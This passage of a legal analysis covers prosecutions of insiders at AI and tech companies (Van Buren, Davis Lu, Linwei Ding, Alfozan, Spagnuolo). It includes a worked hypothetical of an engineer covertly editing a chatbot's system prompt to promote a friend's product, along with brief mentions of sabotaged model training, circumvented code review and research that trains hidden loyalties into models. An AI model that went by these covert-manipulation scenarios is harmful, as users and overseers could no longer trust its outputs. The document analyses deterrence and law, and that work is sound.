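In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), a property company lent an employee a laptop for recording information about possible purchases. He decided to go into business for himself and, before returning the laptop, permanently erased its files, including evidence of his own misconduct. In an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, the Seventh Circuit let the company's civil suit go ahead, reasoning that the employee's disloyalty had ended his authority to use the laptop even though the company had not blocked his access.

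The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. John* (2010). Dimetriace John, an account manager at Citigroup, gave her half-brother details of at least 76 corporate customers' accounts, and he and his accomplices ran up $78,750 in fraudulent charges. Her job allowed her to view and print all of this information. The court still upheld her conviction because she knew she was breaking company policy to further a crime.

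The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the big American AI developers, reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Nosal* (2012). David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded people still working there to download its confidential lists for his new business. They used their own logins, so the court held that they had broken only the firm's rules on use, which was not a crime under the Act. His accomplices later borrowed a current employee's password after the firm cancelled their own access, and in 2016 a divided panel upheld Nosal's conviction for that.

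The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) settled most of the dispute. In an FBI sting, a man offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own login, although he had been trained never to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received an 18-month sentence.

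The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests largely on the meaning of the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government read it as covering any limit on the circumstances in which someone may look at information. On that reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder to prepare for a meeting but commit a crime by opening the same folder to help write a job application. Barrett read "so" as referring to the one method the definition mentions, using a computer that one has permission to access. On her reading, if the employee can open the folder with that computer, opening it is lawful whatever the reason.

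She also argued from the Act's structure that, just as an outsider either has permission to use a computer or doesn't, the same "gates-up-or-down" question should apply to files and folders inside it. The Act's history also supported her reading, because the 1984 version had expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorised purposes, and Congress removed those words two years later. Finally, the government's reading would have criminalised a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news at work.

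Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent reads the phrase more naturally. He wrote that a valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. In an example close to the support engineer in section 1, a car-rental employee may look up a car's location if somebody reports it stolen, but uses the system to stalk an ex-girlfriend. In another, a scientist with access to nuclear weapons blueprints retrieves them to help an unfriendly country. Thomas thought it absurd for that access to be lawful simply because the scientist sometimes needs the blueprints for work. Barrett conceded that Thomas might have a point if the phrase stood alone, but the Act defines it, and the definition prevails.

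The *Van Buren* majority left open, in a footnote, whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put part of a system off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. The professor Orin Kerr had urged the Court to require a technical barrier. After *Van Buren*, breaking a rule to open a folder only for work is not a crime, but breaking a rule never to open it might be, even if the folder is unlocked. The Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy follows this line. Prosecutors are not to bring cases that rest on a breach of policy, with a narrow exception for policies that completely prohibit access to particular files or accounts.

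### What this means inside an AI company

Which kinds of snooping are federal crimes therefore depends largely on an AI company's permission settings. If every engineer can open the shared code repository, an engineer who reads it for a competitor has not exceeded authorised access, though taking what is in it may be trade-secret theft, a different offence. An engineer who gets into a project's separate repository by guessing a colleague's password commits a crime even if he only looks at the code.

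The same applies to users' conversations. Suppose a support tool lets staff open any user's chats, but a written policy allows this only when the user has asked for help. An engineer who reads a former partner's chats breaks the policy but probably not the Act. If the tool unlocks a conversation only after the user files a request, and the engineer bypasses the lock, prosecutors have a much stronger case. The lock also makes snooping harder, which the evidence in section 2 suggests is the greater benefit.

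Helpful-only models are an obvious candidate for separate permissions. If everyone on the research staff can use one, an employee who asks it for help with a private cyberattack has not exceeded authorised access to the company's system, though the attack would be a crime. If only people on a named list can use it, anyone else who gets in has committed an offence before doing any harm outside the company.

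Internal AI tools make it harder to tell what an employee is authorized to access. Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used one at OpenAI to find documents about executives' travel. A tool that can read only what its user can read doesn't change what the user can access. But some companies might give the tool wider permissions than its user has, and it could then give an employee a document that he could not have opened himself. A prosecutor would say that the employee had reached an area that was off limits to him, and his lawyer would say that the company had given him access through the tool. *Van Buren* doesn't resolve this, and it would be simpler for the company to give the tool only the employee's permissions.

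Barrett objected that under the government's reading, whether employees were criminals would depend on how their employer worded its rules. Under her own reading, it depends on the employer's settings, and Thomas pointed out that an employee who opens a blocked games folder to play solitaire would be a criminal. Her reading is still an improvement, because someone who has to get around a block knows that the company doesn't want them there.

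### Deliberate damage

*Van Buren* gives much less protection to insiders who destroy data or systems, because the damage offence does not depend on whether they were allowed to log in.

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing a local report, identifies the company as Eaton. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, Lu began to sabotage his employer after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access. He planted code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in, and a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. The company disabled it on 9 September 2019, and thousands of users around the world lost access.

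The department's two press releases differ about that day. One says the company had fired him, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* says it had placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. The second account fits better with his remaining an employee until October.

The proof was unusually good. The name of the kill switch was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of accounts. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain extra privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. He had also deleted encrypted data on the day he had to hand over the laptop, and this attempt to destroy evidence helped show his intent.

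The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and prosecutors charged him with intentional damage in April 2021. A jury convicted him in March 2025. That August, nearly six years after the lockout, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution still to be decided.

Unlike Lu's case, an earlier one depended on the limits of the defendant's authority. Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a Texas software company, and was angry that it had fired a colleague. He deleted more than 600 files, disabled the backups, diverted executives' emails to himself and set a program to cut off remote access after he resigned. The company spent over $130,000 repairing the damage, according to the Fifth Circuit (2017).

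Thomas argued that he could not have caused damage "without authorization" because his job gave him full access and required him to delete files. The court disagreed and held that the offence applies if the person had no permission for that "particular act of damage", according to FindLaw. The judges found it inconceivable that a company would let any employee destroy its system. They also held that the cases on access Thomas relied on did not apply, because those cases concerned other parts of the Act, according to 600camp, a blog about the Fifth Circuit.

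A couple of weeks after the damage, before the FBI had contacted him, Thomas told the colleague whose dismissal had upset him that he might have broken the law. Asked which law, he named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It isn't clear whether he had considered the law before causing the damage.

Juries seem willing to convict in such cases when the records identify a person. In *United States v. Shahulhameed* (Justia, 2015), Toyota traced an attack on its servers to a company laptop and the defendant's user account. An independent investigator and the FBI confirmed the finding, and the jury convicted him after a five-day trial.

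### The engineer and the mattress company

The hard cases are those in which someone misuses a system without breaking into it or damaging it. Suppose that Dana, an engineer at an AI company, is allowed to edit the system prompt of its chatbot. She adds a sentence telling the chatbot to recommend her friend's mattress company whenever anyone asks about beds. She describes the edit in the change record as a formatting fix, and nobody notices for two months.

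She has a valid account, so she has not accessed anything without authorisation. She has not exceeded her authorised access either, since she is allowed to access the prompt and *Van Buren* makes her motive irrelevant. The access offence also requires obtaining information, and she set out only to change it. The computer-fraud clause does not apply either, because it also requires unauthorised or excessive access.

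Damage is more arguable. Dana knowingly sent an instruction to the company's system and had no permission to make that particular change. A prosecutor would say she impaired the chatbot's integrity, which in computer security includes protection against improper changes. One of the acts the court counted against Thomas was falsifying contact details in a notification system, which resembles Dana's edit more than deleting backups does.

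Her lawyer would answer that the chatbot still works exactly as its instructions require, and that the company could remove the sentence in a minute. If any edit made for a bad reason counted as damage, liability under the Act would again depend on motive. The U.S. Supreme Court also described the Act's definitions of damage and loss as concerning technological harms, such as corrupted files, though it was discussing civil claims and did not rule on the damage offence. Her lawyer probably has the better argument, but the question is open enough that a determined prosecutor might bring a case.

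Prosecutors seeking the ten-year maximum would then usually need to prove a loss of $5,000. The Act counts the cost of investigating and restoring the system towards that loss. A proper audit of a chatbot would surely cost more than $5,000, but the company has to document the expense. In *United States v. Umeti* (Agee, 2026), a fraudster in Nigeria challenged both his link to the scheme and the evidence of a $5,000 loss. The court rejected his argument about the link, reversed in part, and sent the case back for resentencing.

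Wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications. The charge doesn't depend on computer access. Dana deceived her employer but took no money from it. In 2020 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of two people who had closed traffic lanes in New Jersey to punish a mayor and lied about the reason, because the object of their scheme was not money or property. Dana's false change record looks similar. Prosecutors would have a better case that she defrauded the chatbot's users. If the sentence she wrote made the chatbot state falsely that the mattresses had won a safety award, she would have used a lie to get customers' money for her friend. If it only made the chatbot call them the best choice, she could say that this was an opinion.

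Other laws may apply if the employee is paid for the misuse. An employee who takes a bribe to betray an employer can be guilty of honest-services fraud even if the employer loses no money. Van Buren was also convicted of this, but an appeals court vacated the conviction because a Supreme Court ruling had narrowed bribery law for public officials. Dana is a private employee, so that ruling would help her less. California's commercial bribery law also makes it a crime for an employee to take more than $250 to misuse her position if she intends to injure or defraud her employer.

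California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, probably fits the unpaid version best. Anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, alters its data or software can be imprisoned for up to three years. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a person can break this law even with a valid login. A California appeals court had read it more narrowly in 2007, in the case of a police officer who looked people up for personal reasons. The law exempts acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work, which do not include promoting a friend's mattresses.

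The main AI laws of 2025 and 2026 add little to the criminal law on insider misuse. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose civil penalties on developers and do not make insider misuse a crime. Texas bans AI systems intentionally designed to encourage suicide, violence or crime, but the penalties are civil, and the ban does not cover a system designed to recommend a mattress.

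| Version of the story | Federal access offences | Federal damage offence | Federal fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana uses her own permission and is unpaid | No | Doubtful | Only if false claims sell mattresses |
| The friend pays her | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| She approves her own edit with a colleague's login | Probably | Doubtful | Only if false claims sell mattresses |
| She also wipes the change history | No | Probably | Only if false claims sell mattresses |
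| The chief executive openly orders the edit | No | No | Only if false claims sell mattresses |

The outcomes in the table unfortunately favour a cautious insider. Dana faces more legal risk for wiping the change history than for misleading the users, and the chief executive faces the least of anyone because the company has consented. In the first row, there may be no federal offence if the chatbot makes no false claims.

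A company can move Dana from the first row to the third by requiring a second engineer to approve every change to the prompt and enforcing this technically. She would then have to get around the control or persuade a colleague, who might refuse or report her. In May 2025, xAI said that somebody had circumvented its code review, which is closer to the third row.

### Britain and China

British law gives prosecutors more scope to charge such misuse. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly secure unauthorised access to a program or data, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Authorisation depends on whether the person had consent for access "of the kind in question".

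British courts first came close to the *Van Buren* result in 1997, when they held that two police officers had not broken the Act by obtaining car-registration details from the police computer for private reasons. Two years later, the House of Lords took a stricter approach in a case about an American Express credit analyst. Her job was to look at certain customers' accounts, but she opened others and passed the details to a man who used them to forge cards. The Lords held that permission to see some accounts did not cover others of the same type. An American court applying *Van Buren* might well have found no offence, because the computer let her in. The Lords still thought the 1997 case had probably been right on its facts, because the officers had asked an authorised operator to run the search.

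In Britain, Dana might face a second charge under the same Act, for an offence that carries up to ten years in prison. It covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about doing so. In a 2006 case about a teenager who had flooded his former employer with emails, the High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving ordinary email, but not email sent to disrupt the server. On that reasoning, a company that lets engineers improve a prompt has not consented to their corrupting it. The prosecution would still have to show that favouring a mattress company makes the data less reliable.

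Prosecutors would probably prefer the Fraud Act 2006. One form of fraud under that Act is dishonestly abusing a position in which one is expected not to act against another's financial interests, intending to make a gain for oneself or someone else. It doesn't require a bribe or a false statement to a customer. An employee who secretly uses her employer's product to win sales for a friend comes close to the textbook case.

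The best-known allegation of sabotage at an AI developer concerns ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It said that rumours of damage involving more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, and that its commercial products were unaffected. In November it sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology.

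Press reports at the time described a civil suit and mentioned no criminal charge. A charge was available under Article 286 of China's Criminal Law, which punishes people who interfere with computer systems, or alter the data and programs in them, if the consequences are serious. A civil suit lets the company keep control of the case, but a postgraduate student is unlikely to have the 8 million yuan claimed, so the claim may work mostly as publicity. That publicity did not prevent a paper with the intern as first author from winning a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, weeks after ByteDance sued.

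### Should hidden manipulation be a crime of its own?

A legislature could close the gap in Dana's case by making it an offence to secretly alter a public AI system to serve an undisclosed interest. The best argument for this is that it would help with detection. If Dana's edit were a crime, the police could get a warrant for the logs, which at present may never be seen by anyone outside the company. Prosecutors could also name her with less legal risk than her employer could. And Nagin's review, described in section 2, suggests that introducing a modest penalty where there was none deters more than lengthening the sentence for something already illegal.

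The case against criminalizing such misuse is largely the one that persuaded the U.S. Supreme Court in *Van Buren*. Laws that depend on a user's purpose tend to cover more and more conduct. Groups that filed briefs in the case warned that the government's reading could reach journalists, people who test websites for racial discrimination, and anyone who uses a pseudonym on Facebook. The government replied that prosecutors would be sensible, but its charging policy at the time said only that such cases "may not be warranted". Under the firmer 2022 policy, prosecutors are not to charge good-faith security research, but a later administration can withdraw that policy without Congress.

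An offence that covered every concealed alteration to an AI system would criminalise some safety research. Scientists deliberately train hidden loyalties into models to learn how to detect them, and these tests work only if some of their colleagues don't know about the alteration. The offence might also cover an engineer who slips his favourite football team into a chatbot's examples, or one who rewrites a clumsy instruction without filling in the required form.

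Careful drafting can deal with much of this. The offence could apply only to systems that the public is using, which would exclude laboratory experiments. It could require that the insider meant to benefit a particular person or group and hid this from the company, which would exclude careless engineers. It could also require that the conduct be wilful. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability involving generative AI, explains that most offences require only that people knew what they were doing, whereas wilful offences require that they also knew it was unlawful. The offence would then not cover the football fan or most people who break trivial rules.

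Each limit makes convictions harder. Generative models often behave in ways their makers did not expect, and the guide suggests that this may shield developers from liability. Dana's sentence about mattresses is clearly deliberate, but an engineer who achieved the same result through the training data could call it an accident.

Careful drafting of the offence is much less help with executives. If the offence depends on deceiving the company, a chief executive who orders a covert change to the AI system commits no crime, and neither does the engineer who carries it out. If it depends on deceiving users, it covers the chief executive, but it may also cover every developer that keeps its system prompt confidential. Many instructions in these prompts serve the company's interests in ordinary ways, such as telling the chatbot not to discuss a competitor's prices.

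One way to avoid this problem is to base the offence on what the developer has told the public. If a company publishes rules saying that its chatbot does not favour advertisers, anyone at any rank who knowingly makes it favour them would commit the offence by making those rules false. A court could compare the published rule with the hidden instruction without having to decide what counts as a fair answer. But a developer that published nothing could never break the law, so the offence would work only if developers also had a duty to publish.

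## When can staff be prosecuted for taking or trading on secrets?

Prosecutors can usually charge an insider who copies, records or bets on a company's secrets, even if the insider had permission to see them. After *Van Buren*, a valid login defeats most federal charges of improper access, but it doesn't excuse what a person does with the information afterwards. The main American prosecutions of AI-company staff so far, those of Linwei Ding, Abdulrahman Alfozan and Michele Spagnuolo, all concern secrets. A jury has convicted Ding, while Alfozan and Spagnuolo have not been tried and are presumed innocent.

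### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models. He was authorised to read confidential designs for Google's chips and for the systems that make thousands of them work together. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying this material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year, using a roundabout method that helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

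Less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for training large models. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

Google's monitoring flagged a later batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks, and in that time he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. On 29 December Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It only then searched his past activity and found the original uploads, which had been in its logs for up to 19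 months. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

He was charged in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). To prove that offence, prosecutors must show that:

1. the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and that it had economic value because others didn't know it
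2. it related to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce
3. the defendant knowingly took or copied it without authorisation
4. the defendant meant it to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner.

Ding's permission to read the files was no answer, because Google had not authorised him to copy them for himself.

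In February 2025 the grand jury raised the theft counts against Ding to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. For economic espionage, prosecutors need not prove a link to commerce or harm to the owner, but they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. When Ding tried to have the espionage counts dismissed, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft (Courthouse News).

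Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal laws. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They also said that the documents were not trade secrets and that Ding had never used or tried to sell them. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

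Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage less than seven months after the jury convicted him. Chhabria thought there was overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he copied the files. But the evidence that Ding hoped to do business with the Chinese government came from September to December 2023, months after the copying had ended. Chhabria wrote in his order that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer that December, which prosecutors might have charged as a separate theft, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury that way.

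On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding had faced a theoretical maximum of 175 years on the espionage and theft counts combined. The one-day difference may be important to him, because a sentence of a year or more for theft can make a permanent resident much easier to deport.

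The sentence was still twice the top of the zero-to-six-month range that the federal sentencing guidelines recommended. That range depends heavily on the financial loss the defendant caused or intended. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing, and pointed to the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). If the court had found that he intended a loss of $10 million, the guidelines would have recommended more than five years. An insider caught before using a stolen AI secret may therefore get a short sentence, however valuable the secret would have been to a competitor.

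Other trade-secret cases have ended more severely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile-detection technology from a Californian defence company, pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice.

Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

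### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the OpenAI conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that its executives used. The company concluded that someone had put it there two days earlier. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out where the recorder came from and who had planted it. The room had no camera, but cameras nearby had recorded Alfozan close to it about six times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which prosecutors say filmed him checking behind the television (KSAT). The company dismissed him and referred the case to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

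The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted intentionally, that the speakers could reasonably expect nobody to be recording them, and that there was a federal link, such as a business whose operations affect interstate commerce. They don't have to prove that the recorder worked, that the conversations contained trade secrets, or what the defendant planned to do with them.

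That made the charge quick to bring. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* reports that OpenAI had recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. A trade-secret charge would have required prosecutors to identify a secret he had taken, and at that point they could not say what he had recorded.

In a later filing, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan's laptop held over 160 hours of recordings, that he had recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks, and that at least one of those meetings was between OpenAI and a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and say prosecutors have shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. A judge has kept him in custody as a flight risk, and his lawyers have asked again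 for bail.

Federal interception law has a large gap that favours executives, because it generally allows people to record conversations they are part of, unless they do so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An executive who secretly recorded the same meetings while taking part in them might therefore commit no federal offence. California law, however, requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

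### Michele Spagnuolo and the search rankings

Spagnuolo, an Italian security engineer at Google who lives in Switzerland, allegedly used the company's "Year in Search" rankings to bet on Polymarket before Google published them in December 2025. Prosecutors say he looked up the rankings at least twice with an internal tool. He first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the year's most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd after Google's figures changed. He allegedly bet about $2.75 million in total and made about $1.2 million, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*.

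People online began to guess that AlphaRaccoon, the account that placed the bets, belonged to a Google insider, and its username then disappeared. Investigators traced cryptocurrency from it to another account opened with Spagnuolo's Italian identity card, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). Polymarket says its own systems had also flagged the trading.

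The FBI arrested him in New York on 27 May 2026, and he was released on bail of $2.25 million (Mediafax's *Un angajat Google este acuzat că a câștigat ilegal peste 1,2 milioane*). He faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives markets, sued him for commodities fraud.

The two fraud charges require different proof. Wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property. Prosecutors argue that the rankings were Google's property and that the employee deceived Google by secretly using them for himself. Commodities fraud doesn't require the information to be property, but derivatives law must cover the bets. The CFTC says they were swaps, contracts whose payout depends on an event with economic consequences. Sidley notes that this may be hard to show for a list of popular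 searches, since the consequences fall mainly on Google's own revenue.

His lawyers moved to dismiss the charges on 2 September. The title of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) sums up their position. Prosecutors allege that Google treated the rankings as highly confidential, but a Google spokesperson said the tool he used was available to all employees, which may have made the prosecution harder.

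### Aleynikov and products that are never sold

The commerce requirement in the trade-secret law is broader than it used to be because of the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs. On his last day there, in June 2009, he uploaded source code for the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. He was leaving for a start-up that planned to build a similar system. A jury convicted him in 2010 of stealing trade secrets and transporting stolen property, and he was sentenced to just over eight years in prison.

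The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed both convictions in 2012. At the time, the trade-secret law applied only to secrets in a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman used its trading system internally and did not intend to sell it, so the court held that the law did not cover the code. It rejected the stolen-property charge because he had taken only intangible code, not a physical object.

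Congress amended the law that December, and it now covers a secret related to any product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. An AI engineer who took the weights of a model used only internally could have made Aleynikov's argument under the old wording, but prosecutors can now reply that the model helps build services the developer sells. The hardest remaining case is probably a research model that the developer never means to use in a product, such as one deliberately made deceptive for study. Even then, the techniques behind it might relate to a commercial product.

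The amendment didn't apply to Aleynikov, because criminal laws cannot apply retroactively. New York State prosecuted him instead, under a state law against copying secret scientific material, and its highest court upheld that conviction in 2018, nearly nine years after the upload.

### Chastain and secrets without a price

A more recent case limits the use of wire-fraud charges. Nathaniel Chastain was a manager at OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles called NFTs. He helped choose which NFTs to feature on its homepage, bought some before they appeared there, and sold them after the publicity raised their price. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and money laundering in 2023.

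The Second Circuit vacated the conviction on 31 July 2025 because the trial judge had not properly told the jury when confidential information counts as property. According to Sidley's summary of the ruling, the information must have independent economic value to the business, much like a trade secret, and its misuse must cause commercial harm. Sidley also reports that the court thought the list of featured NFTs was not central to OpenSea's business.

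Without some limit of this kind, any employee who profited from a confidential fact could face 20 years in prison. A similar worry influenced the Supreme Court in *Van Buren*. But the rule makes guilt depend on how much the employer's secret was worth, even though the employee's betrayal is the same either way. It also encourages prosecutors to describe every secret as highly valuable. According to Sidley, the Spagnuolo complaint covers at length how much "Year in Search" is worth to Google in advertising and user engagement.

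The table applies both rulings to secrets that AI staff might take or trade on. Courts have not decided most of these questions, so the answers are estimates.

| Information | Trade secret? | Property for wire fraud after *Chastain*? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model on sale | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of a model that the developer uses only internally | Very probably | Yes |
| Release date of the next model | Arguable | Arguable |
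| Plan to dismiss the chief executive | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| One user's conversation with a chatbot | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Release dates matter most in practice, because staff can bet on them. A developer could argue that it spends heavily on a launch and that competitors would change their plans if they knew the date. The defence would argue that the company still launched on the day it chose and lost nothing through the bet. OpenAI's unnamed trader has apparently never been charged, so that case does not show how a court would rule.

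A commodities fraud charge may fit such a bet better than it fits Spagnuolo's, because a major model release can move the share prices of chipmakers and software companies. If an insider uses a secret to buy shares in a listed company, prosecutors can use ordinary insider-trading law, under which the property question is seldom an obstacle.

### Keeping the secret secret at trial

To prove that something was a trade secret, prosecutors have to show a jury what it was. Federal law requires the judge to protect the secret, for example by sealing documents, and since 2016 the owner has had the right to explain under seal why it should stay confidential. If the judge orders disclosure anyway, prosecutors can appeal before the trial continues.

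Prosecutors can also keep an indictment vague on purpose. The one against Ding described seven broad categories of secrets, such as the software that manages Google's chips, without revealing how any of it works. But his lawyers disputed that the documents were secrets, so the details had to come out in evidence. A trial is riskier for an AI company whose secret is a single training technique that an expert could grasp in a sentence than for one whose secrets fill thousands of pages of chip specifications.

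The prosecution must also show that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Google could point to restricted access, logs, security training and a signed confidentiality agreement. If a developer kept research documents where any employee could find them, as some of OpenAI's staff alleged the company did, a defence lawyer would have an obvious argument that its measures were not reasonable.

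### When the suspect is abroad

The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Saudi Arabia. FBI agents searched Ding's home the day before his flight to Beijing, and arrested Alfozan three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A week's delay in either case might have put the suspect out of reach. Spagnuolo worked in Switzerland but was arrested in New York. If he had stayed in Switzerland, American prosecutors would probably have had to persuade the Swiss authorities that his conduct was also a crime under Swiss law.

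American law applies to some conduct overseas. The trade-secret statute covers theft abroad if the thief is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if any act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. Copying from an American server probably counts as such an act. It is less certain how far the derivatives law applies overseas, and Sidley expects this to be an issue in Spagnuolo's case.

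English law is weaker against people who simply take secrets. In a 1978 case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, the High Court held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. An engineer at a London AI laboratory who copies secrets for a start-up might still commit fraud by abusing his position. If he does it for a foreign power, the National Security Act 2023 makes obtaining or disclosing a trade secret a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

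### Whether the company calls the police

Prosecutors depend on the employer for most of their evidence, and an employer may prefer to handle things quietly. OpenAI referred Alfozan to the FBI but dealt with its prediction-market trader by dismissing them, and ByteDance sued its intern. When Google first caught Ding uploading files, it relied on his signed assurance that he had deleted them.

Referring a case for prosecution places heavy demands on the company. Sidley warns employers to expect subpoenas, interviews and requests for trial testimony, and says investigators may examine the company's revenue model and relations with advertisers to prove what a secret was worth. A company that expects to spend months on this to punish one bettor might reasonably decide that dismissal is enough, even though the dismissed employee may keep the profit.

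### What the cases can show about deterrence

None of these prosecutions is for misusing an AI model. Ding copied designs for chips and data centres, Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations, and Spagnuolo allegedly bet on marketing data. If Alfozan had only used OpenAI's internal AI tool to look up executives' meetings, it is hard to see what prosecutors would have charged him with. Staff who follow the news could conclude that taking documents is dangerous, but they would learn nothing about the risk they would run by altering a model or giving it a secret loyalty.

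The time between act and arrest varied widely:

| Defendant | Alleged conduct began | Arrest | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | May 2022 | 6 March 2024 | 21 months | January 2026 |
| Spagnuolo | October 2025 | 27 May 2026 | 7 months | None yet |
| Alfozan | September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | About a month | None yet |

The delay in Ding's case was long mostly because Google took 19 months to find the uploads. He was arrested about ten weeks later. Since the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the sentence, the missed uploads probably weakened deterrence more than the short prison term did. An engineer could reasonably infer from this case that careful copying goes unnoticed for a year, and that Ding might have got away with it if he had not uploaded more later.

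The formal penalties look small beside what a thief could gain. Spagnuolo allegedly made $1.2 million. Suppose, hypothetically, that an insider expecting the same gain thought he had a 10% chance of being caught. His total loss from being caught would have to exceed $12 million to deter him. At a 50% chance, it would have to exceed $2.4 million. Ding's fine and restitution came to about $214,000. He also lost a Google career and nearly a year of his freedom, which he may well value more than that, but it would be difficult for all these losses to add up to $12 million.

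Unvested shares can deter an insider, but only until they vest. Alfozan received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined OpenAI. Prosecutors say that when a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to come home and work on AI, he agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. If that is true, the shares kept him at the company and also gave him a reason to avoid detection until they vested. After that, prosecution would have been the main remaining threat, as in the worked example in section 2.

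Nobody can tell from a handful of cases whether other staff changed their behaviour, because people who were deterred leave no record. If the allegations are true, Ding's indictment did not stop Spagnuolo, and neither Spagnuolo's arrest nor Ding's sentence, which came only weeks earlier, stopped Alfozan. The defendants are also a skewed sample, because their employers noticed and cooperated, or their bets were visible to strangers.

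National security concerns may also skew which cases prosecutors bring. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if a country other than China had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, an insider who steals for an American competitor may face a lower risk of prosecution than Ding did, and may be aware of that.

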